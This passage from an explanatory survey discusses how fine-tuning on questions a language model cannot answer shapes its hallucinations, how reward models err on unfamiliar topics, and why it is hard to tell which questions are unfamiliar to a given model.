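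With the density-based evidence that Carlotti and colleagues proposed, predictions return to an even split across classes far from the training data, without training on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. However, the method needs a good estimate of where the training data lie. Training on stand-ins doesn't need that estimate, but the developer has to guess which unfamiliar inputs matter.

### Questions that a language model cannot answer

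Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on example questions and answers. Some of these may concern facts the model never learned, so they can stand in for unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that such examples shape the model's errors. When the model later meets an unfamiliar question, its made-up answer tends to resemble the answers in those examples.

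When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a training question, it can best lower its loss by giving the kind of answer such questions usually have. If those answers are specific names or dates, the model learns to state names and dates when it does not know. If the developer replaces them with "I don't know", the model learns to write that instead, and it tends to do so on new unfamiliar questions as well. Kang, Wallace and colleagues confirmed this in controlled experiments on trivia and multiple-choice exam questions, using both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The pattern is close to the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues had earlier described in classifiers.

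Researchers also applied the idea to reward models, which score a language model's text during reinforcement learning. A reward model can be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, and if it gives false statements high scores, the language model learns to make them. Controlling how the reward model errs on unfamiliar material made the training more effective at improving the accuracy of biographies and plot summaries.

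Training on unfamiliar examples keeps confidence down only if the training signal also encourages something other than a guess. The HotpotQA model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers had trained on many questions without evidence, but it still became certain of its guesses.

It is hard to tell which training examples are unfamiliar to a particular model. A large model may easily answer a question about an obscure battle that a small model cannot. Labelling the question "I don't know" would teach the large model to decline questions it can answer, but keeping the ordinary answer would teach the small model to make up answers. Developers could sort the questions by the model's own confidence, but that confidence may be wrong, since it is what the training is meant to correct.
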